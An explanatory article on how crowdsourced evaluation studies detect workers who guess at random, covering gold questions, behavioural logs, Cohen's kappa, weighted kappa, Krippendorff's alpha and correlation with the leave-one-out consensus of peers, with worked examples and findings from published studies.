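# Detecting crowd workers who guess at random, using kappa and correlation with their peers

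## Crowdsourced evaluations and workers who guess

In a crowdsourced evaluation, researchers recruit many people through an online marketplace to judge the outputs of computer systems for small payments. Researchers use these studies to compare translations, summaries, synthetic voices, generated images and chatbot answers, and to label data for training and testing models. The best-known marketplaces are Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), which launched in 2005, and Prolific, which caters to academic researchers. Single judgments are noisy, so researchers usually collect several for each item and combine them into a consensus by taking the majority or the mean.

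Some crowd workers guess at random instead of judging the items they are paid to judge. Because several people judge the same items, these workers can be detected by how often they agree with the others, which is only as often as chance would predict. Two statistics measure this. Cohen's kappa measures the agreement between one worker's labels and another's, corrected for chance. A correlation compares one worker's answers with the consensus of the other workers. A value at or below zero on either statistic suggests that the worker is guessing.

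### The table of judgments

Suppose a team wants to rank six chatbots. It collects 300 prompts, puts two chatbots' answers to each prompt side by side, and asks workers which answer is better. Each pair of answers is one item. Five workers judge every item and each worker judges 30 items, so the team needs 50 workers. The raw result is a long table with one row per judgment:

| Worker | Item | Systems (left, right) | Label |
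|---|---|---|---|
| W1 | 17 | Chatbot A, Chatbot B | left |
| W2 | 17 | Chatbot A, Chatbot B | left |
| W3 | 17 | Chatbot A, Chatbot B | right |
| W1 | 18 | Chatbot C, Chatbot A | right |
| W3 | 18 | Chatbot C, Chatbot A | left |
| W4 | 18 | Chatbot C, Chatbot A | right |

In these six rows, W3 disagreed twice with two peers who agreed with each other. That means very little so far, because someone flipping a coin would do so one time in four, and a careful reader with unusual taste might do so just as often. Telling a guesser from such a reader takes many more rows.

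How the team assigns the items affects whether it can compare two workers directly. If it splits the 300 items into ten fixed batches of 30, every worker has four peers who judged the same 30 items. If it assigns the items at random, the 120 peer judgments on a worker's items are spread over 49 other people, or about two and a half items each, which is far too few for a direct comparison. The team can still compare each worker with the consensus.

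Crowdsourced evaluations can be very large. *Reference-Free Image Quality Assessment for Virtual Try-On via Human Feedback* (Hirakawa, Wada and colleagues, 2026) ranked 14 programs that redraw a photographed person in a new garment. The study used 62,688 images and 2,139 fixed questionnaires of 50 tasks each, and several workers filled in each questionnaire. Workers rated images on a three-step scale from "unnatural" to "natural", and an image's score was its mean rating. Each item involved one system, whereas a chatbot comparison involves two.

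### Why workers guess

Pay is the obvious reason workers guess. MTurk workers are paid per completed task, which rewards speed over care, as *Gender Disparities in StackOverflow's Community-Based Question Answering* (2026) points out. If the chatbot team offers 20 cents per comparison, a worker who spends 90 seconds reading both answers makes $8 an hour, while one who clicks after five seconds makes $144 an hour for as long as the items last.

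The design of the task affects how many workers cheat. *Increasing cheat robustness of crowdsourcing tasks* (Eickhoff and de Vries, 2012) reports on two jobs run on a marketplace in 2010 and 2011. It counts a worker as a cheater on a set of ten judgments if the worker missed a simple test question or disagreed with the majority on at least half of the set. The cheating rate was 37.3% for a routine job, judging whether web pages matched search queries, and 2.2% for an unfamiliar one, judging whether pages suited children and filling in a short survey. The routine job also drew fewer cheaters when it was less repetitive. After known-answer questions were added, the rate was 28.4% with one page and ten queries, and 18.5% with ten unrelated pairs of page and query. Batches of ten or more tasks attracted more cheating than smaller ones. The marketplaces have changed too much since then for these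 rates to carry over, but routine, repetitive work plausibly still attracts more cheating. This is a concern for chatbot comparisons, which offer hundreds of similar-looking items and require only one click for each.

Plenty of bad data comes from workers who are trying. After three pilots, Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025), in *Real-World Summarization*, paid 124 Prolific workers to mark errors in short AI-written hotel blurbs. Each worker got eight ordinary items and two with an obvious planted mistake. Workers earned £8 an hour, plus a bonus of £4.60 an hour if they caught the planted mistakes. Only 24% did. The usual fault was marking too much. Workers seem to have marked facts as errors when they could not quickly find them in the hotel's description, and the problem was worse with longer descriptions. An overly hard task seems a more likely explanation than three-quarters of the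 workers guessing.

### Kinds of bad worker

In *How Much Spam Can You Take?*, Vuurens, de Vries and Eickhoff (2011) made an early attempt to sort bad workers into types. They paid 33 MTurk workers to rate, on a five-point scale, how well 100 documents answered search queries, and compared each of the 850 votes with the majority vote on the same document.

| Type | Behaviour | Share of workers | Votes matching the majority |
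|---|---|---|---|
| Proper | reads and judges well enough | 55% | 75% |
| Random spammer | answers without reading, hides it by varying the answers | 21% | 20% |
| Semi-random spammer | mostly guesses, answers some questions properly | 9% | 52% |
| Uniform spammer | repeats one or two labels | 9% | 35% |
| Sloppy | reads, but judges imprecisely | 6% | 45% |

The 20% for random spammers is what guessing among five labels would give. The smaller categories contain only two or three people each, and the majority votes used as the truth included the spammers' own votes, so the table is more useful for naming the types of worker than for estimating how common each type is.

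Their random spammer is a guesser, whose answers are statistically independent of what the items contain. Their uniform spammer is a fixed responder, who clicks "left" on every or nearly every chatbot pair. If the team shuffles which chatbot appears on the left, this worker's votes are spread across the systems much like a guesser's. Otherwise, they go to whichever system is on the left. Fixed responders can also look better than they are. For example, always answering "irrelevant" often matches the majority when most documents are irrelevant.

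Sloppy workers differ from both because their answers do carry some information. So do the answers of workers who reverse the scale, a type missing from the 2011 list. These workers read both chatbot answers carefully but misread the instructions, so they pick the worse answer or treat 1 as the best rating when it is the worst. Their kappa and correlation with their peers are well below zero. If the team can establish the mistake, it can recover good data by flipping the labels instead of discarding them.

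Bots used to be scripts that clicked at random, which made them statistically equivalent to workers who guess. But when a worker pastes the items into a language model, or a software agent does the whole job, the answers depend on the content. In *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), researchers ran the same five-minute survey on Prolific and MTurk, with about 50 people on each. They flagged 8% of the Prolific respondents and 83.7% of the MTurk respondents for using a language model. About 41% of the MTurk respondents also shared closely related internet addresses, which suggests that they were not all separate people. Low agreement with peers would be a poor way to find respondents who use a language model, since the model may well give the majority answer.

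### Checks that use other information

The standard defence is the gold question, an item with a known answer that the researchers hide among the rest. Gold questions are easy to explain but only partly effective. In Eickhoff and de Vries's relevance job, they reduced the share of cheaters from 37.3% to 28.4%.

If a team puts four gold questions among a worker's chatbot pairs and requires three right answers, a guesser passes 31% of the time, while a careful worker who gives the expected answer 85% of the time fails 11% of the time. Using ten gold questions and requiring seven right answers lowers those figures to 17% and 5%, but the team then pays for ten judgments per worker that provide no information about the chatbots. Vuurens and colleagues also object that gold questions leave no room for honest differences of opinion and that experienced spammers know about them. A question with an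 unambiguous answer tends to look like a test, so a spammer can answer it properly and guess the others, which may be how the semi-random spammer in their table came about.

Attention checks use questions with even more obvious answers. In *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026), three of every 30 posts told the worker which label to select, and the researchers dropped anyone who missed two. For ratings of model answers, the data collection in *Play Favorites* (2025) included responses that the team had deliberately written to deserve low marks. Such checks show whether a worker is reading, but they give little evidence of whether the worker can judge two decent answers or is human. Two language models, Gemma 3 and o3-mini, passed the check that most of Schmidtová and colleagues' workers failed. Some checks are harder to automate. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) cites a benchmark in which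 98% of Prolific respondents passed a video-based check, compared with 17% of AI agents, though such figures can quickly become outdated.

Many studies also admit only workers with a high approval rate, the share of past work that requesters accepted, but this is a weak filter. In Eickhoff and de Vries's experiments, raising the required rate from 95% to 99% lowered the cheater rate only from 28.4% to 26.2%. Restricting the job to workers in the United States cut it to 8.4%, but the batch then took 140 hours instead of about three. *Brexit Means Brexit* (2026) suggests that the filter is weak because requesters hesitate to reject bad work when workers can retaliate on review sites. That study required 98% approval and at least 1,000 past tasks, and still found prolific workers labelling Reddit posts without reading them, some at random and some by a fixed strategy.

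Workers' behaviour on the page is a richer source of evidence. Rzeszotarski and Kittur (2011), in *Instrumenting the Crowd*, recorded clicks, scrolling, mouse movement and pauses while MTurk workers ticked the nouns in a list of words. A simple model used the number of clicks, the number of boxes touched and a timing discrepancy to predict whether a submission would pass their quality bar. It was 83% accurate, compared with 63% for assuming that every submission passed. Time on task alone is less reliable than it seems. The time MTurk recorded differed from the time people actually spent by an average of 21 seconds on a 73-second task, because workers accept several tasks at once and leave them open. Fifteen of the 200 submissions had no log. The model also needed correctly scored examples to learn from, although one trained on a reading test also worked on the noun task.

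The simplest behavioural check is whether the worker opened the item at all. Eickhoff and de Vries included one non-English page in every ten and asked for each page's language, which workers could not answer reliably without visiting the page. For speech or video, the equivalent is to log whether the worker played the sample to the end. A sample that never played is strong evidence of guessing, but one that did may have played in another tab while the worker did something else.

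### Why studies turn to the other workers

Many chatbot pairs have no known answer, which is why people are asked to judge them. A team can plant pairs in which one answer is gibberish, but these test workers only on the easiest items in the study. Behavioural logs have to be set up before the first worker starts, and anyone who downloads a published set of judgments usually gets only the table. That table already contains the other workers' answers, so it can be used to compare a worker with peers who judged the same pairs.

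Researchers use kappa and correlation with peers to screen workers, often on top of other checks. *Generative Action Tell-Tales* (2025) collected ratings of human motion in AI-generated videos from 246 people, of whom 193 passed checks for consistency and outlying ratings. The team then correlated each remaining person's ratings with the mean of the others and dropped everyone below 0.55, a cutoff it chose by trial. This left 121 raters for one question and 141 for the other. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (2025) scored each worker by average Cohen's kappa with every other worker. Hirakawa and colleagues removed workers who missed planted tasks, gave the same answer more than 80% of the time, or disagreed with the majority more than 60% of the time. Someone guessing evenly among three labels would disagree about 67% of the time, only a little above the 60% limit. Together these rules cut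 1,149,144 judgments to 480,412.

Rzeszotarski and Kittur note that peer agreement requires several judgments of the same item, is open to gaming and majority effects, and works badly where many different answers are valid. However, in simulations by Vuurens and colleagues with half the workers spamming, a set of methods based on the workers' own votes recovered the true labels 9% more accurately than gold questions with majority voting. This result is encouraging but not conclusive, because the methods also collected extra votes on disputed items and the simulated spammers behaved as programmed.

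### How often papers report any of this

*Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,603 papers published in the main computational linguistics venues between 2018 and 2025, covering 2,667 labelling or judging tasks. A language model extracted the details, matching the researchers' agreed answers 79.9% of the time, about as often as two human coders matched each other. The papers gave some account of who the workers were for 90.4% of tasks and the number of items for 86.0%, but they mentioned training for only 18.7% and provided usable guidelines for only 34.1%.

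| Share of tasks for which the paper | 2018–21 | 2022–25 |
|---|---|---|
| used crowd workers only | 46.7% | 25.0% |
| gave the total number of workers | 49.5% | 68.4% |
| gave the number of workers per item | 68.9% | 63.2% |
| gave the number of items per worker | 16.4% | 25.2% |
| mentioned whether workers received pay | 37.5% | 63.3% |
| mentioned training | 12.9% | 21.0% |
| named a measure of agreement | 34.5% | 42.0% |
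| mentioned filtering after collection | 28.1% | 23.9% |

Most of these figures have improved, though from a low base. Some of the tasks without an agreement measure had only one worker, so they could not have one. The worst row for detecting guessers is items per worker, which three in four papers still omit even though it determines how much evidence there is about each worker.

The drop in filtering is probably not a concern, because crowdsourcing fell by almost half and teams have less reason to filter experts or colleagues. Filtering or some other validation appears in 72% of crowdsourced tasks on social and subjective topics and in 62.5% of other crowdsourced tasks. These figures are uncertain because papers describe filtering so vaguely that human coders agreed on the filtering question only 66% of the time, which is not far above chance.

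Evaluations of model outputs, which are used to rank models, report less about their workers and quality checks than studies that build datasets do. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 284 papers from 2024 and 2025 in which people judged longer machine-written texts. Only 6% mentioned filtering the data, and 22% mentioned any procedure for ensuring quality. Of the 284, 65% did not say where they had recruited workers, and 23% did not say how many they used. Among papers that gave the number, the median was three. Part of the gap between this 6% and the 24% in the larger survey is due to sampling, because Kunilovskaya and colleagues searched for papers whose titles or abstracts mentioned human annotation. Both teams could count only what papers reported, so some papers that mention no screening may have screened their workers carefully, and readers of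 their rankings cannot tell which.

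## Cohen's kappa for a single worker

The psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced kappa in 1960 for two raters who sort the same items into categories. To screen a crowd worker, a researcher treats the worker as one rater and either a single peer or the consensus of several peers as the other.

### The formula and an example

The formula is

kappa = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the observed agreement, meaning the share of items on which the two labels match, and p_e is the agreement that chance alone would produce. To find p_e, take each label in turn, multiply its share of the worker's answers by its share of the reference's, and add up the products. The sum is how often the two would match if each kept the same label frequencies but paid no attention to the items.

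Suppose a worker judged 50 pairs of chatbot answers, choosing A if the left answer was better and B if the right one was.

| | Reference A | Reference B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker A | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Worker B | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Total | 28 | 22 | 50 |

The labels match on 32 of the 50 pairs, so p_o = 0.64. The worker chose A 60% of the time and the reference is A 56% of the time, so they would both be A by chance on 0.6 × 0.56 = 0.336 of the pairs and both B on 0.4 × 0.44 = 0.176. That makes p_e = 0.512, and kappa is 0.128 / 0.488, or about 0.26. The 64% agreement rate is therefore only about a quarter of the way from chance to full agreement.

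Suppose the worker had clicked A on every pair. The labels would match on the 28 pairs where the reference is A, so p_o = 0.56. Chance agreement would be 1 × 0.56 + 0 × 0.44 = 0.56, so kappa would be 0. A worker who always clicks A gets a kappa of 0 against any reference that contains both labels. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of AI harms described on social media, reports a kappa of 0.000 wherever one annotator chose the dominant label every time.

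If the reference also contains only one label, p_e is 1 and the formula becomes 0 / 0. In *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026), the raters gave all 11 benchmarks the same score on one question, so kappa was undefined despite perfect agreement. A screening script needs a rule for this case because many programs return a missing value, which is not below any threshold. A worker who clicked A throughout an easy batch could then pass unnoticed.

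### Why kappa and correlation share a sign

For two-way labels, kappa is closely related to the ordinary (Pearson) correlation. Let X be 1 when the worker chose A and 0 otherwise, let Y be the same for the reference, and let p and q be their shares of A. The labels match when X and Y are both 1 or both 0, so

p_o = mean(XY) + mean((1 − X)(1 − Y)) = 1 − p − q + 2 mean(XY)

p_e = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 1 − p − q + 2pq

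Subtracting the second line from the first gives

p_o − p_e = 2 (mean(XY) − pq) = 2 cov(X, Y)

Kappa's numerator is therefore twice the covariance. In the 50-pair example the covariance is 0.40 − 0.336 = 0.064, and twice that is the 0.128 found above. Kappa divides twice the covariance by 1 − p_e, while correlation divides the covariance by the product of the two standard deviations. Both divisors are positive, so the two statistics always have the same sign.

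The cell counts show the same thing. If a and d are the counts of the two kinds of match, and b and c are the counts of the two kinds of mismatch, *Never mind the metrics* (2022) gives kappa as 2(ad − bc) divided by a sum of products of the table's totals. *Better to be in agreement than in bad company* (2022) gives correlation with the same ad − bc in the numerator. Here ad − bc is 20 × 12 − 10 × 8 = 160.

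The values are also close, at 0.262 for kappa and 0.263 for correlation. *A Linear Relationship between Correlation and Cohen's Kappa for Binary Data* (Sahu and Demirtas, 2024) proves that kappa is never larger than correlation in absolute value, and that the two are equal only when both raters use each label at the same rate or when both statistics are zero. Kappa can reach −1 only if both raters split their labels 50/50. With a threshold of exactly zero, a team flags the same workers with either statistic, as long as it uses the same reference for both.

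With more than two labels, kappa and correlation can differ widely. Sahu and Demirtas describe two raters who use the numbers 1 to 6 and match on 80% of the items. If the matches are all 1s and 6s, the correlation is 0.905. If they are all 3s and 4s and the mismatches involve the other numbers, it is −0.62. Kappa is 0.7 in both cases because it ignores the order of the labels.

### What zero and negative values mean

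A guesser's labels are independent of the items, so in the long run the covariance is zero and kappa is close to zero. On a few items, kappa is above zero about half the time by chance, so a slightly negative kappa is no worse a sign than a slightly positive one.

A worker's kappa depends as much on the reference's accuracy as on the worker's own. If the two labels are equally common and the two raters' errors are unrelated, kappa equals (2a − 1)(2b − 1), where a is the worker's chance of being right and b is the reference's. Two people who are each right 80% of the time get 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. A careful worker paired with a guesser gets zero, because 2 × 0.5 − 1 is zero. Kappa can also be positive because both raters make the same mistakes. Paun, Carpenter and colleagues (2018), in *Comparing Bayesian Models of Annotation*, list this problem among the known faults of such measures.

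A kappa well below zero on a decent number of items is unlikely to come from guessing and usually indicates that the worker reversed the scale. If the worker in the example had swapped every A and B, p_o would be 0.36, p_e would be 0.488 and kappa would be −0.25.

### From pairs of people to a score for each worker

Kappa compares two raters, but a crowdsourced study may have hundreds. The simplest way to score one worker is to compute kappa with each peer and take the mean, as *Balancing Quality and Variation* did. This works when workers label fixed batches, but not when items are assigned at random and two workers share only a couple of them. With two shared items and two possible labels, kappa can only be −1, 0, 1 or undefined, so the mean is mostly noise.

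Pooling is better for sparse data. The researcher puts all the worker's comparisons with peers into a single table and computes one kappa. In the chatbot study, this gives 120 comparisons per worker under either kind of assignment. These provide less evidence than 120 separate items would, because the worker judged only 30 pairs and each judgment appears four times.

The researcher can also compute kappa against the majority of the other workers, called the leave-one-out consensus. Majorities are more accurate than individuals, so workers who are doing the task score higher. If all workers are right 80% of the time, independently of each other, a worker's kappa averages 0.36 with single peers and 0.56 with the majority of four. An even number of peers can produce ties, which occur on about 15% of the items in this example. Dropping the tied items removes some of the hardest ones, and breaking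 the ties at random adds noise.

Peers who guess also lower the scores of careful workers. If half the peers guess, a careful worker's mean kappa falls from 0.36 to 0.18. This is one reason to remove the worst workers first and then recompute everyone else's score.

### Leaving out the worker's own vote

Comparing every worker with the same majority label for each item makes guessers look better than they are, because the majority includes the worker's own vote.

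Suppose a guesser and two peers label an item. If the peers agree, they determine the majority, and the guesser matches it half the time. If they disagree, the guesser's vote decides the majority, so the guesser always matches it. With two equally common labels, the guesser's kappa equals the share of items on which the peers are evenly split. The table gives this value for peers of varying accuracy whose errors are independent.

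| Accuracy of each peer | 3 workers per item | 5 workers per item | 7 workers per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| 70% | 0.42 | 0.26 | 0.19 |
| 50% (everyone guesses) | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.31 |

The correct value in every cell is zero. The inflation is worst with three workers per item, a common number in published studies, and it grows as the peers get worse. If every worker guessed at random, having three workers per item would give each of them a kappa of about 0.5. Leaving the worker out of the majority eliminates this inflation.

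### Ordered scales and sparse overlap

Plain kappa counts a 4 against a 5 as the same disagreement as a 1 against a 5. *Weighted kappa* (Cohen, 1968) introduced a version that gives partial credit for near misses. It is 1 minus the ratio of the average observed disagreement to the average disagreement expected by chance. Disagreement is usually measured as the number of steps between the ratings (linear weights) or the square of that number (quadratic weights).

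Suppose two workers rate items on a five-point scale, and they and the reference use all five ratings equally often. Both workers match the reference on 40% of the items. The first is off by one step on the rest, while the second reads a quarter of the items and guesses the others. Plain kappa is 0.25 for both. The first worker's kappa rises to 0.63 with linear weights and 0.85 with quadratic weights, while the second's stays at 0.25 with either. Weighted kappa is therefore much better than plain kappa for screening workers who give ratings. Quadratic weights also extend the covariance result to scales of any length, because expected minus observed disagreement is again twice the covariance, so quadratic weighted kappa has the same sign as the correlation between the two sets of ratings.

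For tables with many gaps, researchers often use Krippendorff's alpha, which is also 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. It works with any number of raters and any pattern of missing judgments, and it can use step or squared-step distances. For two raters with complete data and unordered labels, alpha roughly equals Cohen's kappa only when both raters have the same label frequencies. This is because alpha computes chance agreement from everyone's labels combined, whereas kappa uses each rater's own frequencies. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement measures, describes the two as equivalent for such data without the condition on frequencies.

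The difference matters for fixed responders. The worker who clicked A on all 50 pairs has a kappa of 0 but an alpha of −0.27. *Metric Hub* (2026), a catalogue of data quality measures, describes an alpha below zero as systematic disagreement. Here the negative value comes from a worker who never looked at the items, so a team that uses alpha should check label counts before concluding that a worker reversed the scale.

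*Efficient Annotator Reliability Assessment with EffiARA* (Cook, Vasilakes and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that turns alpha into a score for each worker. It computes alpha between each pair of annotators who share at least a set number of items, then averages each annotator's values, giving more weight to reliable partners. Because the weights depend on the scores, the tool repeats the calculation until the scores stop changing much. It can also include how consistently an annotator labels the same item twice, and the scores can serve as voting weights. In one project on Chinese news, replacing the least reliable annotator with a more reliable one raised average alpha from 0.396 to 0.465. Some of that rise was bound to happen, because replacing the person who agrees least with the others raises average agreement even if that person's labels were correct.

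### When one label dominates

Kappa falls when most items have the same label, even if the workers' accuracy stays the same. The table shows kappa for two workers who are each right 90% of the time, with independent errors, as one of two labels becomes more common.

| Share of items with the common label | Observed agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
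| 80% | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.53 |
| 90% | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.39 |
| 95% | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.25 |
| 99% | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.07 |

The workers agree equally often in every row, but chance agreement rises until it is close to perfect agreement. Nearly all the information about who is paying attention comes from the rare items, which make up only one in a hundred items in the last row.

*SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) checked whether AI models follow the behaviour rules that their developers publish. Three Prolific raters labelled 60 model responses as compliant or not compliant. The kappas for the three pairs of raters were 0.226, −0.023 and 0.014, so the three raters' average kappas were 0.10, 0.12 and −0.004. A rule that flags anyone whose average is at or below zero would flag the third rater.

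Ahmed and colleagues say the values are low because most of the responses were compliant. That is a good reason for all three scores to be low, but it does not explain why the third rater's is the lowest. The third rater also scored lowest with the study's three AI judges, averaging 0.001 against 0.25 and 0.17 for the other two. The third rater may have guessed, applied a different standard, or been unlucky on a handful of non-compliant responses. Sixty responses, few of them non-compliant, are not enough to tell.

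Some researchers respond by reporting measures that a dominant label does not pull down. In *BanTMedQA* (2026), a set of medical questions and answers in Bangla, two raters each chose "agree" for 95% of the pairs they checked. They matched on 90.4% of the pairs, but chance agreement was 90.5%, so kappa was −0.011. The paper also reports Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently, as 0.894, and PABAK (prevalence-adjusted, bias-adjusted kappa) as 0.808. For two labels, PABAK is twice the raw agreement minus one, as *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) notes.

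AC1 and PABAK are a poor choice for catching guessers. Two people who each clicked "agree" on a random 95% of the pairs would get almost exactly the same AC1 and PABAK as the real raters. Someone who clicked "agree" every time would score higher still, with an AC1 of about 0.95 and a PABAK of 0.90. The low kappa reflected a real lack of agreement about which pairs were bad. By the paper's own percentages, when one rater objected to a pair, the other also objected only about 4% of the time, roughly the rate expected by chance. *BanTMedQA* is careful not to claim high agreement beyond chance, and it kept only the pairs that both raters endorsed.

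It is better to avoid the problem when designing the study. In side-by-side comparisons, shuffling which system appears on the left keeps the two labels close to balanced, even if one chatbot wins almost every time. The team must then compute kappa on "left" and "right", because recoding the votes as "new chatbot" and "old chatbot" makes one label dominant again. For ratings and yes/no questions, the team can include more items that are likely to get the rare label.

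Weighted kappa and correlation are also unreliable when ratings vary little. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), two annotators rated summaries of legal reasoning and gave almost everything a 4 or 5. According to the paper, small fluctuations in such ratings can change kappa widely, even pushing it below zero. On a citation measure with well-spread values, linear weighted kappa was 0.91 and correlation was 0.86.

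### Why a fixed cut-off does not carry over

Many papers interpret kappa with the 1977 Landis and Koch scale, which *Explanation Needs in App Reviews* (2023) sets out: up to 0.20 is at most slight agreement, 0.21 to 0.40 is fair, 0.41 to 0.60 is moderate, 0.61 to 0.80 is substantial, and anything higher is almost perfect. James points out that these thresholds are not universally accepted, and there are good reasons not to carry them over from one study to another, though at least one evaluation has used 0.20 as a cutoff to remove bad workers one at a time.

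A worker's kappa also depends on how hard the question is. In *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026), the same annotators reached a Fleiss's kappa (a version for more than two raters) of 0.63 on whether an answer was complete, but only 0.12 to 0.27 on its relevance, its structure and whether it stayed within scope. On scope, annotators each marked between 1 and 13 of 30 outputs as below target, and the paper attributes the disagreement to how people read the scoring guide. A cut-off of 0.2 would pass a typical annotator on completeness but could fail the same person on another question. *Can LLMs Follow the Pulse of a Crisis?* (2026) admitted only annotators with a kappa of at least 0.65 in a trial round, and all 14 candidates passed. That threshold would probably have excluded nearly everyone on the drug discovery questions.

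The mix of labels can affect kappa just as much, whether the rater is a person or a model. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), which tests whether coding agents overstep their limits, compared an AI judge, Gemini 3 Flash, with human annotators. The judge's kappa was 0.85 for violations involving reading files, but −0.01 and −0.02 for two kinds of violation that hardly ever occurred.

A worker's kappa also depends on whom they are compared with. Workers who are right 70% of the time on balanced two-way items have a mean kappa of 0.16 with single peers, so a cut-off of 0.2 would flag the typical worker in the study. The same workers average 0.31 against the majority of four peers, and most of them pass, given enough items.

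A worker who guesses at random has an expected kappa of zero on any question with any mix of labels, but how far careful workers score above zero varies between studies. It is therefore more useful to plot the scores of all workers in the same study and look for a separate group around zero than to apply a threshold from another study. If there is no gap, kappa cannot separate the guessers from the others in that study, even with such a threshold.

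### The TREC 2011 pipeline

*Managing the Quality of Large-Scale Crowdsourcing*, by Vuurens, de Vries and Eickhoff, describes an early large-scale attempt to screen workers purely by comparison with their peers. It was their entry for the 2011 crowdsourcing track of the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a long-running series of shared tests for search technology. They needed at least five judgments on each of 2,165 pairs of a search query and a web page, and used no gold questions or entry tests. Workers judged ten pairs per job, choosing among five labels from "totally relevant" to "empty/corrupt".

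The score for detecting guessers was the average squared distance between a worker's labels and the consensus. This is the observed disagreement in quadratic weighted kappa, without the correction for chance. A separate score for fixed responders counted their disagreements with peers inside repeating patterns of labels, because a worker who sticks to the middle of the scale is never very far from the consensus.

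The pipeline ran as a loop:

1. Post enough jobs on MTurk to get five judgments per pair, and wait until workers have finished them all.
2. Score every worker against the others.
3. Remove the workers with the most random-looking answers, along with all their judgments, but stop while every pair still has at least four judgments.
4. Post the missing judgments as new jobs and start again, until every remaining worker passes.

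The removal is gradual because guessers distort the consensus and with it everyone's scores, so each removal makes the next decision more reliable. In simulations for their earlier paper, Vuurens and colleagues found that with up to half the workers spamming, this approach removed fewer good workers than gold questions did.

In the TREC run, the team made 543 evaluations of 503 workers (40 were evaluated twice, once for each of two batches) and rejected 281 of them, along with 45% of the 20,840 judgments. After the team reduced the labels to relevant or not relevant, the accepted judgments matched the consensus 78.9% of the time and the rejected ones 55.4%. The second figure is close to 50%, as expected if most of the rejected workers were guessing. The run cost $66.85, partly because the team did not pay the workers it rejected.

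Some of the workers who failed probably deserved to be paid. Of the 40 people who worked on both batches, 13 passed in one and failed in the other. The researchers reviewed 61 pairs on which these workers were at least two labels away from the consensus. They did not see who had chosen which label, and they sided with the worker 36% of the time. Four of the 13 would have passed if the researchers' own judgments had replaced the consensus. Most of those four workers' disagreements were on three topics where the search request seemed to contradict the general instructions.

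The track's other task had no loop, because the organisers supplied a finished table of 19,033 relevant-or-not labels from 762 workers. The team first rejected 256 workers who gave the same label more than 80% of the time. It then repeatedly removed the worker who agreed least with the others, planning to stop when every remaining worker had at least 70% agreement. That would have left a fifth of the pairs with no judgments, so the team lowered the threshold to 62%, which removed another 148 workers.

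Even then, 31% of the pairs had at most one accepted worker. The accepted workers agreed with the consensus 85.5% of the time, but Vuurens and colleagues warn that this is an overestimate, because on many pairs the consensus was a single worker's own vote.

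## Correlation with the consensus of the other workers

When workers rate items on a scale, a researcher can check each worker by correlating their ratings with the other workers' average rating of each item. Workers who read the items tend to give higher ratings to the ones their peers rated highly, so their correlation is positive. For workers who guess at random, both the correlation and kappa are close to zero.

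### Computing the correlation

Suppose workers rate how natural samples of synthetic speech sound, from 1 to 5. To check one worker, the researcher:

1. takes the samples that this worker rated;
2. averages the other workers' ratings of each sample, leaving out the worker's own;
3. computes the Pearson correlation between the worker's ratings and those averages.

| Sample | Four peers' ratings | Peer average | Worker's rating |
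|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5, 4, 5, 4 | 4.5 | 4 |
| 2 | 4, 4, 3, 5 | 4.0 | 3 |
| 3 | 3, 4, 3, 4 | 3.5 | 2 |
| 4 | 3, 2, 3, 4 | 3.0 | 2 |
| 5 | 2, 3, 2, 1 | 2.0 | 1 |
| 6 | 4, 5, 5, 4 | 4.5 | 3 |

The correlation is 0.93, so this worker orders the samples almost exactly as the peers do. But the worker is also about a point stricter and matches an individual peer in only 5 of the 24 comparisons (21%), while picking one of the five ratings at random would match 20% of the time. A screen based on exact agreement would throw out one of the best workers in the study. Quadratic weighted kappa gives credit for near misses, but the one-point gap still lowers it to 0.55.

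The same calculation works for side-by-side chatbot comparisons. The researcher codes "left" as 1 and "right" as 0, so the peer average is the share of peers who chose "left". Using the average avoids the ties that a majority vote can produce when the number of peers is even. In the kappa example, the workers who are each right 80% of the time have a correlation of 0.50 with the average of four peers.

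A fixed responder who rates everything 3 has a standard deviation of zero, so their correlation is undefined (0 / 0), whereas their kappa would be 0. The screening script needs to treat this case the same way as an undefined kappa. Someone who rates everything 3 except for a single 4 does get a correlation, but it depends entirely on whether that one item happened to be good.

### Strict and lenient workers

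Most raters differ from their peers in strictness by less than the worker in the example does. *A Framework for Simulating Subjective Experiments* (Viola and Janowski, 2025) fitted a model to ratings from earlier multimedia quality experiments. In the model, each score is the item's true quality plus the viewer's bias (how lenient or strict they are) plus random noise. Across 423 estimates, the bias had a standard deviation of 0.34 points on a five-point scale, and the noise was typically about 0.65 points.

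A worker's own bias has no effect on their correlation, because adding a constant to every rating leaves a correlation unchanged. If the same four peers rate every item in a batch, their biases don't affect it either, because they shift all the averages equally. But if the team assigns items at random, one sample may get four lenient peers and the next four strict ones. With the values above, this adds about a quarter to the noise variance of a four-person average. The usual fix is to subtract each worker's mean from all their ratings before averaging. This is safe when items are assigned at random, but not when one worker happened to get all the bad samples.

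Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues (2026), in *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?*, attribute a much larger effect to strictness. They recruited 124 Prolific workers to read transcripts in which one person recommends films to another, and to rate 18 qualities such as accuracy, usefulness and rapport on a five-point scale. After they dropped seven workers, the 200 transcripts had about five ratings each. They estimated how much of the variation in ratings came from differences between the transcripts. This share was zero for 17 of the 18 qualities in a model that ignored who gave each rating, but between 0.12 (for humanness) and 0.30 (for accuracy and satisfaction) in a model that gave every worker a personal baseline. Müller and colleagues conclude that the workers agreed on the order of the transcripts but used the scale differently.

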